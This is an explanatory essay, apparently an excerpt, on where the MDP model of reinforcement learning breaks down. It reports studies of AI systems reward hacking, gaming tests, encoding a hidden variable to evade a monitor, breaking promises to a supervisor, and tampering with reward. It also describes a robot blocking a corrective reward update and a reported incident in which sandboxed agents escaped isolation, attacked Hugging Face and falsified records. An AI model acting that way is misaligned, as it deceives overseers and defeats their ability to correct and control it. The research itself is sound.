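In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the score for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model, whose tests earned nothing from the later code score, simply sorted the list. It got a lower training reward than the other model but did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The prompts told both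 models to program badly, because Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to show an improvement.)

In the second environment, the model summarized invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each one from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit, even though a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and then to use the tone of the summary to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its reward dropped sharply.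 The MONA model earned about 0.4 with or without the swap.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants one box in the hole. Each box earns 1, but a camera ends the run as soon as it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for agents trained with PPO:

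| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out using it every time. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training rewards, not only by steering exploration away from the hack.

### What approval costs and where it fails

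Training with MONA means giving up strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognize as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. The reward in Go is exact, so giving up the move would have no benefit. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

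It also does not prevent single-step hacking. In the programming environment, the model could still hard-code the expected answers to its tests in the second step. An agent can also flatter or mislead the overseer about the action it is proposing now. The designer has to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that this may be a severe constraint for a strongly superhuman agent, though they don't know how severe. Longer hacks also remain possible, because an agent may take the first step of one because it looks good for other reasons, then find the second step worthwhile by itself.

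Whether MONA prevents reward hacking depends largely on where the approval comes from. In one experiment, the researchers approved each loan summary based on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The hack returned, and the agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through tone. Approval has to reflect whether a plan seems good before its result is known. If the overseer waits to see the result, or asks someone who can predict it accurately, the agent again has an incentive to produce results that merely score well. At the extreme, approval based on the final reward of the whole run turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

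Heath tested a more realistic source of approval in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to the hack, and approval was the difference between the estimates. The best run showed no hacking but delivered one box as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Most results came from a single run per setting, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hack back.

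### Rewards and penalties in the wrong place

Defining rewards on transitions lets a designer penalize how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. But the designer must also choose the size of each penalty, and may choose wrongly. In the courier example, if the penalty for trampling the flowers is below 0.82, the robot tramples them just as it would if the company had omitted the penalty.

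A small reward for a useful step can do more harm. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give a three-state example that we can adapt to the courier. The robot waits at the depot with reward 0, and a parcel arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. The robot then goes to the customer's gate, where it receives a reward of −1 per step because it blocks the pavement. From there it can deliver the parcel for a reward of 100 and return to the depot. The designer knows that reaching the gate is a good sign and gives the gate a proxy reward of 5.

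| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every parcel | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stand at the gate forever | −1 | 5 |

A full delivery takes 102 steps on average, nearly all of them spent waiting for the next parcel. The robot gets more proxy reward by never leaving the gate, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Any proxy reward above about 1 for standing there has the same effect. The designer has confused reward with value, because the gate is worth reaching only for what comes next. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem here, because without discounting it gives no reward for standing still.

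Learning the reward from people's judgments can introduce the same error. Someone who compares two short clips will probably prefer the one in which the robot gets closer to its goal, even if it hasn't arrived. The usual formula attributes that preference to the rewards within the clip. Van Roy points to an early experiment with human comparisons on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent climbed the ladder and stayed at the top. To correct this, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 adding the value of the clip's last state to its score and learning the reward and value functions together. A preference for the clip that ends near the key can then count as evidence about that state's value, without making the top of the ladder a goal in itself.

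## Where the model stops describing trained agents

An MDP defines the reward that training optimizes, but the trained agent may pursue something else, even if the designer got the reward exactly right.

### Optimized for reward, or optimizing for it

*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes being optimized for an objective from optimizing for it. Evolution selected humans for replication, but few people care about replication as such. If they did, Mikulik notes, far more of them would donate sperm or eggs. A bottle cap is also heavily optimized, but it has no objective of its own. A trained policy might resemble the human, the bottle cap or neither.

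In Mikulik's example, an agent learns to find the exits of mazes where the exit door is always red. It is then tested in mazes with blue exits and scattered red objects. It might still find the exits, or it might walk into walls. It might also go straight to the red objects every time, in which case its skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. This last outcome is now called goal misgeneralization. Choosing a good reward is often called outer alignment, and getting the agent to pursue what that reward stands for is called inner alignment.

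A small policy-gradient calculation shows how the wrong goal can survive training. Suppose the policy chooses between a red exit and a grey dead end, and takes the exit with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w_red + w_exit)))

where the two weights measure how strongly redness and being an exit attract the agent. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and the update then adds η(1 − p) to both weights, where η is the learning rate. The reward scales the update but does not appear in the formula for p. Since the exit is always red, both weights change by the same amount every time. Their sum grows until the agent nearly always takes the exit, while their difference stays where it was before training.

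If the weights start at 1 for red and 0 for exit, the trained agent will choose a red object over a blue exit 73% of the time. If they start the other way round, it will do so 27% of the time. Both agents behave identically throughout training and earn the same reward.

Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin is probably responding to the rubbish and the bin when it does so, and the update strengthens those responses. If the robot later works out that pressing its own reward button would reinforce button-pressing, it has a reason not to press the button,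 because that reinforcement would lead it to stop tidying up.

On this view, a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement rather than a statement of what is good. Reward shaping fits this description well, because a designer who gives a bonus for progress doesn't value the bonus for its own sake.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, such as PPO and REINFORCE. A planner that searches possible futures and scores them with a reward function does use that function when it acts. Q-learning's convergence guarantee would also make reward the target, but only for an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself, and Turner points out that a person who learned this way would inevitably become addicted to any sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world.

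An agent can pursue reward without direct access to it if it has beliefs about what will earn it. People pursue good reputations in the same way, without direct access to what others think of them. Mikulik therefore goes too far in one of his arguments, which says that reward cannot be the policy's objective because the policy has no direct access to it when choosing an action.

### Why training might favour agents that model the reward

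Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it doesn't favour agents that aim at reward over agents that aim at something that always comes with it. In the maze, an agent that wants red things does as well as one that wants reward.

Training on many tasks weakens this answer. Suppose we add a third feature to the calculation, which measures how much an option looks like something the grader (the process that computes the score) will reward. There are ten kinds of task, and in each one this grader feature and one task-specific feature both favor the right choice. Every update then changes the grader feature's weight and one task-specific weight by the same amount. If all the weights start at zero and the agent practises each task equally, the grader feature's weight ends up ten times as large as any of the others. When the two features later favor different options, the agent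 will choose the one the grader feature favors.

Turner recognizes this possibility, but replies that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That is true of behaviour during training, but the toy calculation suggests that the shared feature, if the agent has one, can still determine its actions when following the feature and doing the rewarded activities require different ones. A maze agent has no such feature, whereas a language model has read about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse the language model case.

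*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) adds that reward-seeking would be hard to train away. The usual remedy for an agent that goes to red objects rather than exits is to include blue exits in training, so that going to red objects loses reward. But an agent that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward loses nothing in any environment, so more varied training would not correct its goal.

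### What trained models do

The best-known early demonstration of goal misgeneralization is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The result supports Mikulik's distinction but provides little evidence about reward-seeking, because a small game-playing network has no prior knowledge of graders.

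More recent language models do reason about how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues review findings from Anthropic's reports on its models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

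To measure how much such beliefs matter, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers, for example, list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If both copies write code the way the grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The documents give the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

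Researchers tested four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

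| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, and the result held up in a second test about falsifying reports. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. However, it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else.

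Training that rewards cheating seems to make models shift further towards a grader's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. It shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this effect. Cheating earned reward whether or not the model was told this. What the model learned depended partly on how it interpreted the cheating, which is hard to explain if reward alone determines the model's goal.

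An incident in July 2026 gives evidence from outside a controlled experiment. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. About 60 joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 joined mainly to find solutions or other agents' records.

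The agents could already produce the answers the benchmark expected. They did the extra work because they believed a second check would review their actions and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI never ran such a check, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks. An MDP with the actual scoring rule would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour, because the agents were trying to pass a check that did not exist.

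Not every agent tried to maximize its own score. Some ran experiments to help others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain this, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. METR also relied on AI systems to classify the agents' motives and had little time to check the classifications.

Mikulik and Turner seem right that a reward function doesn't by definition become the agent's goal. Turner also predicted that reward would be at most a secondary motive, which seems less likely to hold for language models than it did in 2022. This evidence doesn't settle whether any model would meet his strict definition of a reward optimizer. One late o3 checkpoint came close, though in an example the researchers hand-picked. When a user asked for an odd number, it gave an even one because a note in the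 prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

### When the agent can reach the reward

Sutton and Barto place the reward beyond the agent's control. In practice, some physical process computes it, such as a program on a server or a person pressing a button. Reward tampering means interfering with that process. The courier that tramples flowers exploits a poor reward function, whereas tampering changes the function's inputs or outputs.

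Suppose the courier starts at the depot and can either begin its rounds or rewire the device that computes its reward. Either choice is permanent, and the first move earns no reward.

| State | What the robot does there | Signal per step after rewiring or delivery | Score per step under the current reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Chooses | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds | Delivers parcels | 10 | 10 |
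| Rewired | Sits still | 100 | 0 |

If the robot maximizes the signals it will receive, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the rounds are worth 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90 and rewiring is worth 900, so it rewires the device. If it instead judges both futures by its current reward function, the rounds are still worth 90, but rewiring is worth 0 because that function gives nothing for sitting still. In their analysis of reward tampering, Tom Everitt and colleagues call this second approach current-reward-function optimization.

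It has a drawback when mistakes need correcting. Suppose the company plans to install a better reward function, which will make the robot work in a way that scores 8 per step by the current function. The rounds will then be worth 72 instead of 90 by the current function, so the robot would give up as much as 18 to block the update. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. That robot has no reason to block the update, but it plans using a false prediction of its own behaviour.

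Judging futures by the current function also fails if the function reads a sensor the robot can fool. If a counter at the customer's door records deliveries, a robot that triggers the counter by hand gets 10 per step even under the current function. To prevent this, designers have to apply the function to what the robot believes is happening, not to the counter's reading. In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx treats reward signals as observations of a hidden value, and the standard MDP as the special case where the signal is also the target. A robot built this way could ignore a signal it knew to be false. But it would need prior assumptions about when signals are reliable, because a signal of 100 looks the same whether it comes from an excellent state or a broken device.

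A policy-gradient agent need not calculate any of these values. If it happens to tamper with its reward during training and the reward goes up, the update makes tampering more likely, whatever the agent was trying to do. Turner advises keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

Direct tampering has been rare in controlled tests. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, models that had learned milder forms of gaming rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of trials. Models look at the grader more often. Højmark and colleagues reported that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. In the July 2026 incident, agents worked together on ways to interfere with the scoring and falsify the records they expected the scorer to read. METR found small falsified passages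 in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

### When the agent is part of the environment

An MDP also assumes that nothing in the environment can alter how the agent chooses, but a physical agent's program runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. The study of such agents is called embedded agency.

Putting the agent inside the world undermines several parts of the MDP. The action value Q^π(s, a) assumes that the agent will follow policy π after taking action a. But a different policy takes over if rain damages the courier's memory or the courier edits its own program. The transition probabilities also assume that the environment carries out the action the policy selects. Finally, a complete model of the world has to include the agent. If the courier has n bits of memory and the rest of the world takes m bits to describe, the full state takes n + m bits, which is more than the courier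 can store.

If the state includes the robot's memory and program, an outside observer can describe the robot and its surroundings together as one Markov process. But the robot's choices are then part of the transitions, so the description has no separate agent choosing among actions. To get a decision problem back, someone has to separate the agent from its environment again. This often works well enough, as it does for a courier robot when nothing on its route can change its program.

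The boundary can also be in the wrong place. OpenAI's benchmark treated each agent as working alone on its task. Once the agents began to communicate, the results of one agent's actions depended on what hundreds of others were doing. Those others changed their plans as they exchanged information, so a state that left them out was not Markov.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan attribute part of the difficulty to the field's emphasis on environments. Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the MDP, but no equivalent for the agent. Q-learning describes one kind of agent but doesn't define agents in general. They also object to treating learning as a search for a solution. An MDP has an optimal policy, so learning can stop once the agent finds it. They want researchers to study agents that keep adapting.

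### Worlds without a Markov state

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward maximization is not enough for intelligent behaviour when the agent has no Markov state. Such an agent needs actions that make its situation easier to understand, as well as actions that move it towards better states. People do this when they tidy a desk before working or write down an address they might forget. Expert Tetris players rotate falling pieces on the screen more than they need to, even though they could rotate them mentally.

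These actions can lead to more reward later, but Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that reward isn't the principle behind them, because the actions first create the conditions in which the agent can pursue reward effectively. They add that the benefit is hard to learn, since an agent that applies the Bellman equation to non-Markov observations treats the missing information as noise.

An example with the courier robot shows what is right about this. Each morning the customer tells the robot, which has no memory, which of two identical doors to use. While the customer is speaking, the robot can chalk the correct door for a reward of −1. Using the correct door later gives a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives 0. We ignore discounting.

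| | Ignores marks later | Follows marks later |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't make a mark | 5 | 5 |
| Makes a mark | 4 | 9 |

The best policy is to make the mark and follow it. But a robot that does neither gains nothing by starting to do only one, so it may need a lot of luck to discover the policy by trial and error.

Defenders of the MDP can point out that reward maximization does explain why the mark is worth making in this example, since 9 is more than 5. We can include the correct door and the chalk mark in the state of a POMDP, and the full history is always a Markov state. If the problem is the effort of remembering or calculating, we can penalize that effort in a larger MDP whose actions include writing things down.

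Harutyunyan and colleagues anticipate both replies. They say that the history-based answer still assumes a complete description of the world that exists independently of the agent, and that the larger MDP replaces one hard optimization problem with another, which might need a still larger one to solve it. These are fair objections to using an MDP to explain how an agent learns. They are weaker objections to the claim that such actions serve reward, because Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that the resulting behaviour may, and should, maximize reward.

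Their alternative principle is coherence, a good fit between the agent and its environment. They propose to represent it by making both the features the agent perceives and the weights it gives them complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. For a feature φ and a weight w whose angles differ by δ, the product is

w∗φ = |w||φ|(cos δ + i sin δ)

where w∗ is w with its angle reversed. The real part is the value the agent can use, and the imaginary part stands for its confusion. At an angle of 60 degrees, the agent gets half the value it would get if the two were aligned, so an action that brings them into line raises the value without any new reward. The paper leaves the algorithms for later work, and it is not yet clear that a robot built this way would learn to use the chalk any sooner.
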